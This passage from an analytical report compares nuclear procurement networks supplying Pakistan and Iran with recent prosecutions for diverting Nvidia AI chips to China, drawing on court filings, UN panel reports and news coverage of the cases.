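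The Wisconsin Project, an American research organisation that follows trade in weapons-related goods, reported the connection in its study *Sidestepping Sanctions*. Jonathan Gerstein, the study's main author, compared the US list with Pakistani import records, the Emirati company register, tender documents and website registration details. The import records showed that Pegasus had been sending NESTACC large quantities of dual-use goods since at least 2014. When Pegasus bid for a contract with a Pakistani state oil and gas company in 2018, it named NESTACC and its owner, G.Q. Mirza, as its local agents. Mirza had also once owned Pegasus's web address.

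The same records show how the network adapted after the listings.

| Supplier in the Emirates | Start of business | Added to the Entity List | Recorded trade with the network in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | Trading by 2014 | March 2020 | NESTACC, until July 2021 |
| Odyssey | Licensed in May 2020 | February 2022 | At least 5 shipments to NESTACC, then more than 80 to Genesis |
| Taantu | Incorporated in March 2022 | Not listed as of June 2023 | More than 40 shipments to Genesis from July to December 2022 |

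Odyssey received its business licence two months after the United States listed Pegasus, and the manager of Pegasus was one of Odyssey's shareholders. In Pakistan, a company called Genesis took over as the main recipient. Mirza was an executive at both Genesis and NESTACC, and Genesis imported goods to NESTACC's address. The Commerce Department listed Odyssey 21 months after it was licensed. Taantu, whose only recorded customer was Genesis, appeared within a month of that listing.

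Each listing restricted the company it named. Odyssey sent Genesis only three shipments in the second half of 2022. But the overall flow did not obviously shrink. Odyssey's deliveries to Genesis averaged about five a month between April 2021 and June 2022, and Taantu's averaged about seven a month afterwards. These counts don't measure the value of the goods, so deliveries of the most sensitive items could still have fallen. The Wisconsin Project concluded that the 2020 listings had complicated the buying without ending it, and urged the Commerce Department to identify the people behind the companies as well.

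The records are strong evidence that the same people continued trading under new names, but much weaker evidence of what happened to the goods inside Pakistan. The customers of Pegasus and NESTACC included the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and Khan Research Laboratories, which A.Q. Khan once ran. The study claims only that some goods "may have been diverted" to such customers. Genesis also bids for Pakistani government contracts, so it may have had civilian reasons to import. A listing is an accusation that a government does not have to prove in court first, and the study includes no reply from Mirza or the companies.

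### Sihai Cheng and the pressure sensors

Prosecutors can obtain e-mails and question witnesses, so a court case may come closer to identifying the end user. One of the best-documented cases is that of Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader who supplied Iran with American pressure sensors. Enrichment plants use such sensors to monitor the gas in centrifuges. The United States requires a licence to export the controlled types to China and bans their export to Iran.

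Cheng had been selling Chinese-made parts to Seyed Abolfazl Shahab Jamili, an Iranian importer, since 2005, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's (2014) summary of the indictment. Drawing on the court papers, the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* quotes a 2007 e-mail in which Jamili told Cheng that the parts were for a "very big" and "secret" project. Jamili sold the parts to Eyvaz Technic, an Iranian company that, according to the European Union, had supplied vacuum equipment to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow.

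In February 2009 Jamili began looking for better sensors from a British or American manufacturer. Cheng approached an employee at the Shanghai subsidiary of MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company. The employee set up two front companies in China to pose as end users. Colleagues in Shanghai also named real Chinese companies as customers on orders they sent to headquarters. Staff in Massachusetts, who did not know the information was false, used it to apply for export licences. When the sensors reached Shanghai, employees there sold them to Cheng, who sent them to Tehran.

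This arrangement was hard for licensing officers to detect because the applicant was an established American manufacturer shipping to its own subsidiary, and some of the named customers were real. Between April 2009 and January 2011 Cheng ordered more than 1,000 sensors, worth over $1.8 million, through the Shanghai office.

A US grand jury indicted Cheng, Jamili and two Iranian companies in November 2013. British authorities arrested Cheng in February 2014 while he was visiting the United Kingdom, and extradited him that December. He pleaded guilty in December 2015 to two counts of conspiracy and four of illegal export, and on 27 January 2016 a judge in Boston sentenced him to nine years in prison. He filed a notice of appeal in February.

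Prosecutors argued that Cheng knew the sensors were for Kalaye Electric, the company responsible for Iran's centrifuge programme, and that he used the threat of war between Iran and the United States to increase his profits. Judge Patti Saris found that he had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon", according to the Massachusetts U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons.

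Official figures for the number of sensors differ. Prosecutors counted 1,185, while *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*, a release from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), gives "nearly 2,000". Another ICE release reported that Cheng had admitted causing the export of 185 sensors to Iran in 2009. The prosecutors' total deserves more weight than ICE's because it matches the orders described in the indictment. A photograph of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, shows MKS sensors on centrifuges at Natanz. It confirms that the plant had such sensors but not that Cheng supplied them.

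MKS cooperated with investigators, who did not treat it as a target. An earlier case had also involved its Shanghai office. Qiang Hu, the sales manager there, was arrested in Massachusetts in May 2012 and later admitted using false end-user information to deliver sensors worth over $6.5 million to unauthorised customers in China. Jamili never stood trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges against him shortly before Cheng's sentencing as part of a prisoner exchange timed to coincide with the start of the Iran nuclear deal, according to *The Chinese smuggler and the Iran deal*.

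### What the UN panel found

The Cheng indictment also helped United Nations investigators link Jamili to Iran's enrichment programme. They had examined a case in which a government intercepted 7,000 steel bellows, flexible metal parts made in China, on their way to him. At first they could not connect him with any company or organisation under UN sanctions.

These investigators belonged to a panel of eight experts that the Security Council set up in 2010 to monitor its sanctions on Iran. Its members came from countries including China and Russia. They could inspect seized goods and interview companies, but they relied on governments to tell them about cases.

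The fullest evidence on methods is in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2014), which covers 30 cases. In each case, governments stopped dual-use items after receiving intelligence that they were for Iran's prohibited nuclear or missile activities. Only three of the items were on the control lists, and governments stopped the rest under catch-all controls.

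The panel could do little to check most of these suspicions, and in all but a few cases it found no further evidence connecting the goods with prohibited activities or sanctioned organisations. It received no shipping papers in eight cases. The papers it did see named private individuals in eight cases, trading companies in five, freight firms in three and companies connected with the petrochemical industry in two.

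One document is rare direct evidence that the cover was deliberate. Investigators found it among the belongings of people buying equipment for the Arak heavy water reactor, a type of plant that can produce plutonium. It contained technical requirements for the reactor, along with an instruction to describe the project's owner as a "Chemical and petrochemical company". The description was plausible because Iran has a large petrochemical industry with a lawful need for similar valves.

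The panel found that front companies were still widely used. Some existed only to buy for prohibited programmes, while others also did legitimate business. They made up a tiny share of all companies, and governments that wanted to make it easy to start a business had trouble identifying them. The panel therefore recommended public registers showing who ultimately owns each company.

Buyers also adapted when governments paid closer attention. The UN Panel of Experts' 2013 report describes an order for 1,767 valves for the Arak reactor. An Iranian agent planned to obtain them in Germany, but had some made in another country after German export officials increased their scrutiny. The company building the reactor had reportedly received 1,163 valves by 2011. The panel's 2015 report describes a later German case in which a Tehran front company buying for Iran's missile programme used successive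 names.

Manufacturers generally impressed the panel with their compliance procedures and willingness to help. The Japanese company Toray, for example, tested a seized sample of carbon fibre and confirmed that it was a controlled grade. The weak point was often an overseas distributor. One manufacturer required the recipient of every shipment to promise, in a letter of assurance, not to resell the product without permission. Another had a written agreement with its distributor to keep its equipment out of Iran. Neither arrangement prevented delivery to an unintended recipient. In the first case, the panel could not tell whether the recipient had ignored or misunderstood the letter.

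Companies and governments sometimes gave conflicting accounts. One state told the panel that an Iranian buyer had approached a company in January 2015 about compressors made by Howden CKD. Howden's parent company, Colfax, replied that neither the manufacturer nor its agents could find any record of the request. The panel was still investigating when it published its report.

Governments reported no new cases to the panel in the year before its 2015 report, and the panel could not confidently explain why. Iran might have bought less while it negotiated with the major powers, or governments might have kept quiet to protect the talks. The second explanation cannot be dismissed, because Britain told the panel in April 2015 that it knew of an active Iranian nuclear purchasing network associated with Kalaye Electric, the company in the Cheng case. The information came too late for the panel to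 investigate.

### UN restrictions since September 2025

The panel's work ended after the 2015 nuclear deal, under which the Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions but could restore them through a procedure, known as snapback, designed so that a veto could not stop it. If a participant formally reported a serious breach by Iran, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

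Russia and China do not accept that UN sanctions on Iran returned. They argue that the United States had abandoned the nuclear deal in 2018, that the European governments had also broken it, and that all the measures expired in October 2025. Iran makes much the same argument, according to an Urdu report by the Iranian news agency Mehr News (2026). The United Kingdom maintains in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* that the sanctions bind every UN member.

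Snapback was also supposed to revive the committee that oversees the sanctions and its panel of experts. But Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the committee had not met in the following year. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts for the panel, but the appointments never won approval. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a US draft resolution to extend the panel's mandate, and the mandate ended ten days later.

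American diplomat Jennifer Locetta told the UN Security Council that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Russian ambassador Vassily Nebenzia replied that the resolution had no legal basis, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

The United States has since proposed a new multilateral monitoring body, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). A group of governments set up a similar team for North Korea after Russia ended UN monitoring there in 2024. Such a team could publish cases, but it would not include Russia and China. The old panel's findings were harder to dismiss as Western claims because Russian and Chinese experts had agreed to them.

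International inspectors currently have little access to Iran. The IAEA withdrew its staff by the end of June 2025, after military attacks on the country began. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that Iran was giving inspectors access only to the Bushehr power station, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). For now, new public evidence about Iranian purchasing has to come mainly from national authorities, many of which belong to governments that are parties to the dispute.

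### How investigators first learned of the cases

Intelligence started more of these cases than anything else. It led governments to all 30 shipments in the panel's 2014 report, as it had led them to the BBC China in 2003. This is partly because a customs officer has little reason to hold ordinary goods such as valves unless someone has warned that the buyer is false. Some cases attributed to intelligence may also have started another way, since a government might use the word to protect an informant or a company that reported an order.

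Informants are easier to identify in court cases. The Karni investigation began with an informant, and officials had enough warning to disable the goods before they were shipped. Frits Veerman, who warned about A.Q. Khan in the 1970s, was also an insider.

A Swedish case described in the UN Panel of Experts' 2013 report began when two banks reported suspicious transactions by Petroinstrument, a small company, in late 2010 and early 2011. Its owner was trying to buy 18 valves for Iran. He had an irregular work history and no training in the equipment. The banks could tell that the payments were odd without knowing what the valves were for.

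In a Finnish case from 2011, a manufacturer agreed to sell a frequency converter, a device that controls the speed of electric motors, to an engineering company in Pakistan. The sale needed no export licence. The Pakistani company's freight firm then asked for the shipping papers to name a company in Tehran as the recipient. A Finnish freight firm made the change without telling the manufacturer, but the airline refused the cargo because its customs code matched an item on a UN list. The freight firms redirected it to a trading company in Dubai, where customs officers impounded it because the documents were inconsistent. The Pakistani company then asked the manufacturer for a new invoice naming the Dubai company as the buyer, but the manufacturer refused. No one was convicted.

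No supplier is known to have started any of these cases, although the makers of Karni's switches and Cheng's sensors helped investigators. The Finnish manufacturer came closest with its refusal, but the airline and customs officers had acted first. These examples probably understate what suppliers do, because when a supplier turns down an odd order, there is usually no shipment to seize and nobody to prosecute, so the refusal is unlikely to appear in a court file or a UN report.

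Some cases cannot be classified. The public accounts of Cheng's prosecution do not explain what first drew attention to him. Hu's arrest 18 months before the indictment may have led investigators back to the Shanghai office, but that is a guess based on the dates. The Commerce Department also did not disclose how it came to suspect Pegasus. Trade records revealed more of that network, but only after the department had named the first companies in it.

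Court files are also biased towards defendants whom prosecutors can reach, so they contain much more about traders who travelled than about the buyers who sent them orders. US agents arrested Karni on holiday in Denver, and British authorities arrested Cheng during a visit. Hamid Reza Hashemi, an American who ran a company in Tehran and shipped carbon fibre to Iran, was arrested when he travelled to the United States in 2012 and convicted the following year. Humayun Khan stayed in Pakistan, out of prosecutors' reach.

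## What prosecutions show about AI chip diversion

Most defendants in the AI chip cases lived or worked in the United States, so American agents could arrest them there rather than wait for them to travel, as they did with Asher Karni. The court papers describe the sellers in detail, citing purchase orders, bank transfers and text messages, but contain much less about the buyers, whom prosecutors usually identify only as customers in China.

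Alan Hao Hsu, his company Hao Global and the broker Ting-Wei Sun have pleaded guilty. Most claims about the other defendants have not been tested in court.

| Case | Goods | Value given by prosecutors | Alleged route to China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s delivered; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | $3.89 million received from China | Malaysia and Thailand | Four people charged, November 2025 |
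| Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper | H100s and H200s | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | From US warehouses, some through Hong Kong | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025; two other men charged by December 2025 |
| Greg Lui, Earthmade Computer | Servers with A100s and H100s | More than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Arrested October 2026; pleaded not guilty |
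| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers, 600 with controlled chips | About $170 million; order never completed | Thailand, as planned | Charged March 2026 |
| Super Micro | Servers with B200s, H100s and H200s | About $2.5 billion in purchases | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang has not appeared in court |
| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 left | None published | Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |

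The sums measure different things, so adding them would not give the value of the chips that reached China. The $2.5 billion is what one buyer spent, the $170 million is the price of an order that nobody filled, and the $3.89 million is money the defendants received.

### Front companies inside the United States

The smallest American case is the clearest example of a front company. Despite its name, Janford Realtor never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, used it to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, in a conspiracy that began in September 2023. The other defendants are Jing Chen, who was in Tampa on a student visa, and Brian Raymond, whose electronics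 company in Alabama allegedly supplied the chips.

The first two shipments, between October 2024 and January 2025, delivered 400 A100s. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has a TPP of about 5,000, just over the legal limit of 4,800. By that measure, 400 A100s are equivalent to roughly 125 H100s. Law enforcement stopped the third and fourth shipments, which contained newer and more powerful chips.

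A property company has no obvious need for AI chips, just as a hospital has no obvious need for 200 spark gaps, so a careful seller might have asked what it wanted them for. But prosecutors allege that the seller, Raymond, was part of the conspiracy. Raymond's own supplier would have seen only an American electronics company buying electronics.

Hsu and Hao Global, his company in the Houston area, dealt in much larger quantities. They pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export, which makes this case better established than most. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in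 transfers that originated in China helped pay for the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing hearing set for February 2026.

Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large IT company in Beijing. The complaint against Gong alleges that buyers obtained Nvidia chips by claiming they were for American customers, or for customers in countries that needed no licence. It also alleges that workers at several American warehouses then relabelled the chips with an invented brand name, and that the export papers described them as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly organised inspectors for a Hong Kong freight firm and discussed what story his company could tell to recover goods that US officers had detained.

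Nuclear buyers seldom needed to disguise the product. Most of the goods in the UN panel's Iranian cases were on no control list, so a buyer could describe them accurately and lie only about the end user. AI chips are on the list, and customs officers can recognise them by name. A smuggler who ships them directly out of the United States therefore has to lie about both the goods and the customer, which gives officers two false statements to detect. The US government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the investigation.

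### Malaysia and Singapore as declared destinations

A seller who names a customer in a country the licensing rules don't cover can describe the goods truthfully. Prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, who owned Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, did this in 2023 and 2024. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, and he faces three counts over the export of servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

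Malaysia and Singapore did not require licences for these purchases, as The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* explains. Lui allegedly gave manufacturers false documents showing end users in those countries, then had freight firms send the servers on to China. Malaysia was also the transit country in a complaint the Department of Justice (2025) announced against two other people in the Los Angeles area.

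According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, the indictment says Lui ordered 27 servers containing H100s from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of his associates e-mailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China. If the e-mail is genuine, it documents the onward leg to China. UN investigators could rarely document the equivalent leg for Iranian purchases.

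Earthmade allegedly received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. Freight firms normally have no reason to pay the company that sold the goods they move, so a bank might have noticed the pattern without knowing what was being shipped. Two Swedish banks had spotted Petroinstrument's Iranian valve order in a similar way.

The end user is less certain. Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, but he did not name a ministry or military unit. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times refers only to buyers in China.

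A supplier may have helped start this case. A November 2026 CBS News investigation, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, reports that the server maker 2CRSi listed another of Lui's companies, Topmost, as an authorised partner. 2CRSi told its shareholders that prosecutors in Los Angeles had sent it a subpoena about a customer "that we ourselves had reported to the authorities". If that customer was Lui, 2CRSi gave investigators at least part of their lead. No supplier is known to have done that in the Pakistani and Iranian cases. Prosecutors have not accused 2CRSi of wrongdoing.

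### The $170 million order that failed

Orders that suppliers reject rarely leave a public record. The case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English is an exception, because conspiracy is a crime even if the goods are never shipped. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* reconstructs the failed purchase from emails and text messages.

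In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company, allegedly posing as a representative of a buyer in Thailand. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. At that point the sale resembled Lui's, with a real seller, a declared buyer in Southeast Asia and a signed promise about the destination. English paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024.

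The hardware company then arranged a compliance review, and English asked it to include Zheng and Kelly in the e-mails. The company's staff noticed that Zheng's company was in China. They also found it "odd" that the recipients included nobody from the Thai company, the declared end user, which was supposedly spending $170 million.

In early February the chipmaker did its own review but could not verify the end user in Thailand, and the purchase fell through. The department did not publish how the chipmaker checked, but a real buyer of 600 advanced servers should have a building to put them in, enough electricity to run them, and staff or customers who want to use them. Neither a name on an order form nor a certificate signed by the person under suspicion is evidence of these.

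The chip maker could make this check because it saw the whole order. Khan's network had divided its purchases among workshops that each saw only a few parts, so a manager in Malaysia who called the customer would have learned only about some metal components for Dubai. An AI chip buyer cannot split a purchase that way, because anyone who wants 600 servers with the same company's chips has to place orders that lead back to that company, even through a reseller.

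In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the charges showed that its "due diligence process works well", because the would-be smugglers failed to clear it and received no chips from Nvidia. That is a fair account of these orders, but it is weaker evidence about the process in general, since a false order that passes the check looks legitimate at the time. Prosecutors in the other cases allege that large numbers of Nvidia chips did reach China.

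The refusal also did little to stop the people behind the order from trying again. In March 2024, after the first deal had stalled, Kelly drafted a message looking for new partners who could act as a "pass through" for customers in China. In April, English allegedly approached the same hardware company on behalf of a second Thai firm and asked for another 500 servers. That purchase also failed, but the attempt resembles the Pakistani network's replacement of Pegasus with Odyssey. A supplier that rejects a company without recording the people behind it may have to start its checks again when they return under another name. Prosecutors charged the three men in 2026.

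### The declared buyer in the Super Micro case

The men who placed the Thai orders did not work for the companies they tried to deceive, but in the largest case, prosecutors allege that insiders at the supplier, the Californian server manufacturer Super Micro, arranged the deception. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun in March 2026. Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and sat on its board. Chang managed sales in its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer". Fortune (2026) reported that Super Micro's shares fell by about 12 per cent in after-hours trading on the day of the arrests.

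The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to the declared buyer only as Company-1, a business in Southeast Asia. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told Company-1's executives what to order. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to the manufacturer's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A freight firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

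Company-1 was therefore a front company in these transactions, even if it also had a genuine business. Its documents had to satisfy both the US government, since the servers could not lawfully go to China without a licence, and the manufacturer's compliance department, which had to approve the allocation of servers to each customer. Liaw and Chang allegedly helped prepare false records meant for colleagues whose job was to prevent such a sale.

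Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that "massive quantities" of them went to China, but it gives a figure only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when it says at least $510 million worth went there. At the price in Lui's purchase order, about $280,000 a server, that would be some 1,800 servers, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted goods, which the department does not allege.

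### Dummy servers and the end-use check

A company that declares itself the end user may have to show the goods to auditors or inspectors. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China when the manufacturer's auditors visited Company-1 in August 2025. The defendants had allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working copies that looked like the real servers. Some of the copies were used again for a Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates to December 2025. Sun allegedly helped prepare the copies and then made false statements to the inspecting officer.

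The deception exploited the limits of end-use checks, which usually confirm only that boxes with the right labels are in the room. Nobody expects a server in storage to respond to a test, because it isn't running. According to the Commerce Department, Pegasus, the Emirati company that supplied Pakistan, had also misled American officials during an end-use check.

IAEA laboratories could compare uranium traces on equipment in Libya with what officials had told inspectors. A chip that has trained a model in China leaves no such traces in a warehouse in Southeast Asia. The IAEA inspectors also had the Libyan government's cooperation, whereas a Commerce Department officer visiting Company-1 depended on the company itself.

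The storage should perhaps have raised questions. AI servers lose value quickly as newer models appear, so a company that had spent billions of dollars on them would have good reason to switch them on. A warehouse full of idle servers can have an innocent explanation, such as a delayed data centre, but that can be checked against a building site and an electricity contract.

The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious, or whether the August audit exposed the scheme. Much of the evidence it published comes from the cover-up. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummy servers for the government inspection. The department did not say who operated the cameras, so it is unclear whether investigators were already watching the warehouse or obtained the recordings later. Prosecutors also describe messages in which the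 defendants, the brokers and executives at Company-1 discussed quantities, delivery addresses in China and ways to mislead the compliance team.

Hiding the diversion created evidence that the diversion alone might not have left, because a replica server prepared for an inspector is hard to explain innocently. A missing server might have been lost, resold or moved to another site.

### Pleas and replies

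Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. He had reached an agreement with prosecutors, and the court set his sentencing for September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, which relays a report in the Taipei Times. His plea makes it much more likely that a scheme like the one prosecutors describe existed, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang knew or did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang, a Taiwanese citizen, has not appeared in court.

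Super Micro is not a defendant. In March, Fox News reported, the company said that two of the three men were employees, whom it had put on leave, and that the third was a contractor, with whom it had ended its relationship. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said later that month that none of the people identified still had a relationship with the company and that Liaw had left the board. In August Super Micro announced that an independent review had found its current senior management did not know about the alleged scheme.

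The Justice Department's account supports part of this defence because it describes the compliance team as a target of the deception. But Super Micro commissioned or accepted the review in its own interest, and a finding about current management does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president and director at the time of the sales. The company also received the revenue from Company-1's orders. These facts do not show that Liang or other executives knew where the servers went, but they make an internal review unlikely to settle the matter.

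MKS Instruments, the American maker of the pressure sensors that Sihai Cheng sent to Iran, had a similar problem on a smaller scale with its Shanghai office. In both cases, people the supplier had reason to trust provided the false paperwork, so headquarters staff were checking documents that their own colleagues had helped arrange.

### Charges in Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwanese prosecutors also allege that insiders took part. On 24 August 2026, the prosecutors' office in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, announced indictments over Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips. *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that the defendants include an employee of Nvidia's Taiwan operation and two from Super Micro. The defendants allegedly produced false papers stating that 130 servers would stay in Taiwan.

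Seventy-four of the servers reached Chinese buyers through places including Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56, which the exporters had declared as bound for Japan. If each server held the usual eight chips, the 74 contained 592 B300s. A B300 does arithmetic more than twice as fast as an H100, so the 74 servers would come to well over 1,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 125 for the two Tampa shipments.

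Customs officers stopped 56 of the 130 servers, or 43 per cent, a good result by the standards of the BBC China seizure. But the 74 servers that got through could work without the others, whereas Libya's centrifuge parts had been useless without rotors.

Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants, while Stan reports nine. The counts probably differ because the ninth person faces separate charges of siphoning funds from a distributor. Prosecutors did not publish the defendants' names or the value of the servers.

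Stan reports that the eight face charges of breach of trust and document forgery. These are offences against an employer or business partner as much as against a trade rule. Prosecutors in Singapore have also relied on fraud law. Alan Wei Zhaolun, an Aperia Group executive, pleaded not guilty there to charges that he and three others misrepresented themselves to obtain Nvidia servers, which then went to China. He also faces money-laundering charges, according to *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026).

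A government that has not adopted the American chip controls can still bring fraud charges against someone who lies to a supplier. Such charges avoid a legal gap that helped some of Khan's suppliers. Malaysian police, for example, cleared SCOPE and argued that the country had broken no treaty. But fraud charges work only if the supplier was deceived. If the manufacturer, broker and buyer all knew the real destination, there might be no victim of fraud.

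Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries have expanded their investigations and that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers.

### Chip and nuclear networks by stage

AI chip diversion networks resemble nuclear procurement networks most closely in the middle of the supply chain, where intermediaries handle paperwork and shipping.

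| Stage | Nuclear networks | AI chip networks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Usually a state programme, acting through front companies | Brokers with customers in China; one alleged sale to the government | Partial match: hidden buyers, but probably more commercial demand |
| Supplier | Many workshops and manufacturers, each making a few parts | Nvidia and a small number of server makers, with resellers | Differ |
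| Paperwork | False end-user certificates and customer names | False end-user statements; sometimes false product descriptions | Match |
| Transit country | Dubai above all; also South Africa and China | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Taiwan, Japan, Indonesia and Hong Kong | Match in method; chip routes are more varied |
| Payment | Cash in one sale to Iran; company payments and bank transfers in others | Large bank transfers, some from China and some through freight firms | Partial match |
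| End user | A few enrichment plants and laboratories, some open to inspectors | Mostly unnamed, and possibly many companies | Differ |

The difference in suppliers matters most for anyone trying to stop a sale. Libya's order alone drew on workshops in many countries, so governments had to warn a large number of firms, many of which had never heard of gas centrifuges. By contrast, every chip in the six main cases came from Nvidia. Super Micro's servers appear in three of those cases, including the failed Thai order, which CRN links to the company. CBS found that Lui had also listed Super Micro among his customers.

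A government can therefore reach most of the supply by talking to a handful of companies, and those companies know what their products are for. SCOPE's managers could plausibly claim to have mistaken centrifuge parts for oil equipment, but anyone who sells a server with eight H100s knows what it is for, even if they don't know who will use it.

The same concentration makes people inside those companies valuable to a smuggler. A corrupt employee at one Malaysian workshop could have supplied Khan with a few types of part, while a corrupt sales manager at a large server maker could approve sales of complete servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Prosecutors charged someone on the supplying side in the Tampa, Super Micro and Taiwanese cases. If the allegations are true, strong checks on outside customers would not have been enough in any of these cases.

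The small number of suppliers also means that each handles an enormous volume of sales. Humayun Khan's order for 200 spark gaps stood out because a hospital needs only a few. But an order for several hundred AI servers is ordinary for a cloud company, and a new company with large plans is not obviously suspicious in such a fast-growing market. Reviewers at the chip maker rejected the Thai order because they could not find a real user, a problem they could not have detected from the order's size alone.

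Transit countries played somewhat different roles in the nuclear and chip cases. Khan's associates used Dubai to gather parts from many workshops for one customer, while the chip hubs receive finished servers that can go to different buyers as soon as they arrive. Japan and Taiwan also appear in the chip cases. Both have strict export controls, so a declared sale to either attracts less suspicion, much as Khan's intermediaries benefited from buying through firms in Turkey and South Africa, countries that belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

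Payments are better documented in the chip cases than in most of the nuclear cases, perhaps because the sums were too large to carry in cash. Prosecutors traced transfers from China in the Tampa and Hao Global cases, and from Malaysian freight firms in Lui's case. These records show who sent the money to the seller, but the sender may be another intermediary.

Investigators know least about the end users. Libya opened its sites to inspectors, but in the American chip cases the evidence usually ends at the port from which the servers left for China, or with an e-mail giving an address there. The cases are good evidence that chips went to China, but they reveal little about whether a start-up, a cloud company or a military laboratory used them. The UN panel on Iran had the same problem and could seldom connect an intercepted item to a particular plant.

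### Lawful purchases by Chinese-owned companies abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without a front company or a false document. CBS News examined two Californian subsidiaries of Chinese companies, with help from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that uses public records to study smuggling. Both subsidiaries bought chips in their own names.

The first, RiCloud AI, is a data centre company in San Jose. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and publicly traded in Hong Kong. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner by December 2025, ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later gained "preferred" status, which gives it priority access to advanced chips. Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about the checks it had made. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

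Such a purchase can be lawful because a sale to a subsidiary in California is domestic. The export controls apply only if the chips later leave the country or someone abroad gains access that the rules cover. An American exporter would have needed a licence to send the same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Janford Realtor's purchases were domestic too, but prosecutors object to the exports that followed and to the lies about where the chips were going.

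This year RiCloud agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a small Taiwanese whisky importer with a net income of $609,000 in 2025. A licensing officer would want to know why a whisky company needed AI servers, just as one might ask why a coffee processor needed forty vacuum pumps. But Agencia had publicly announced its move into data centres in February, and CBS presents no evidence that the servers went to a forbidden user. Agencia did not respond to CBS's request for comment.

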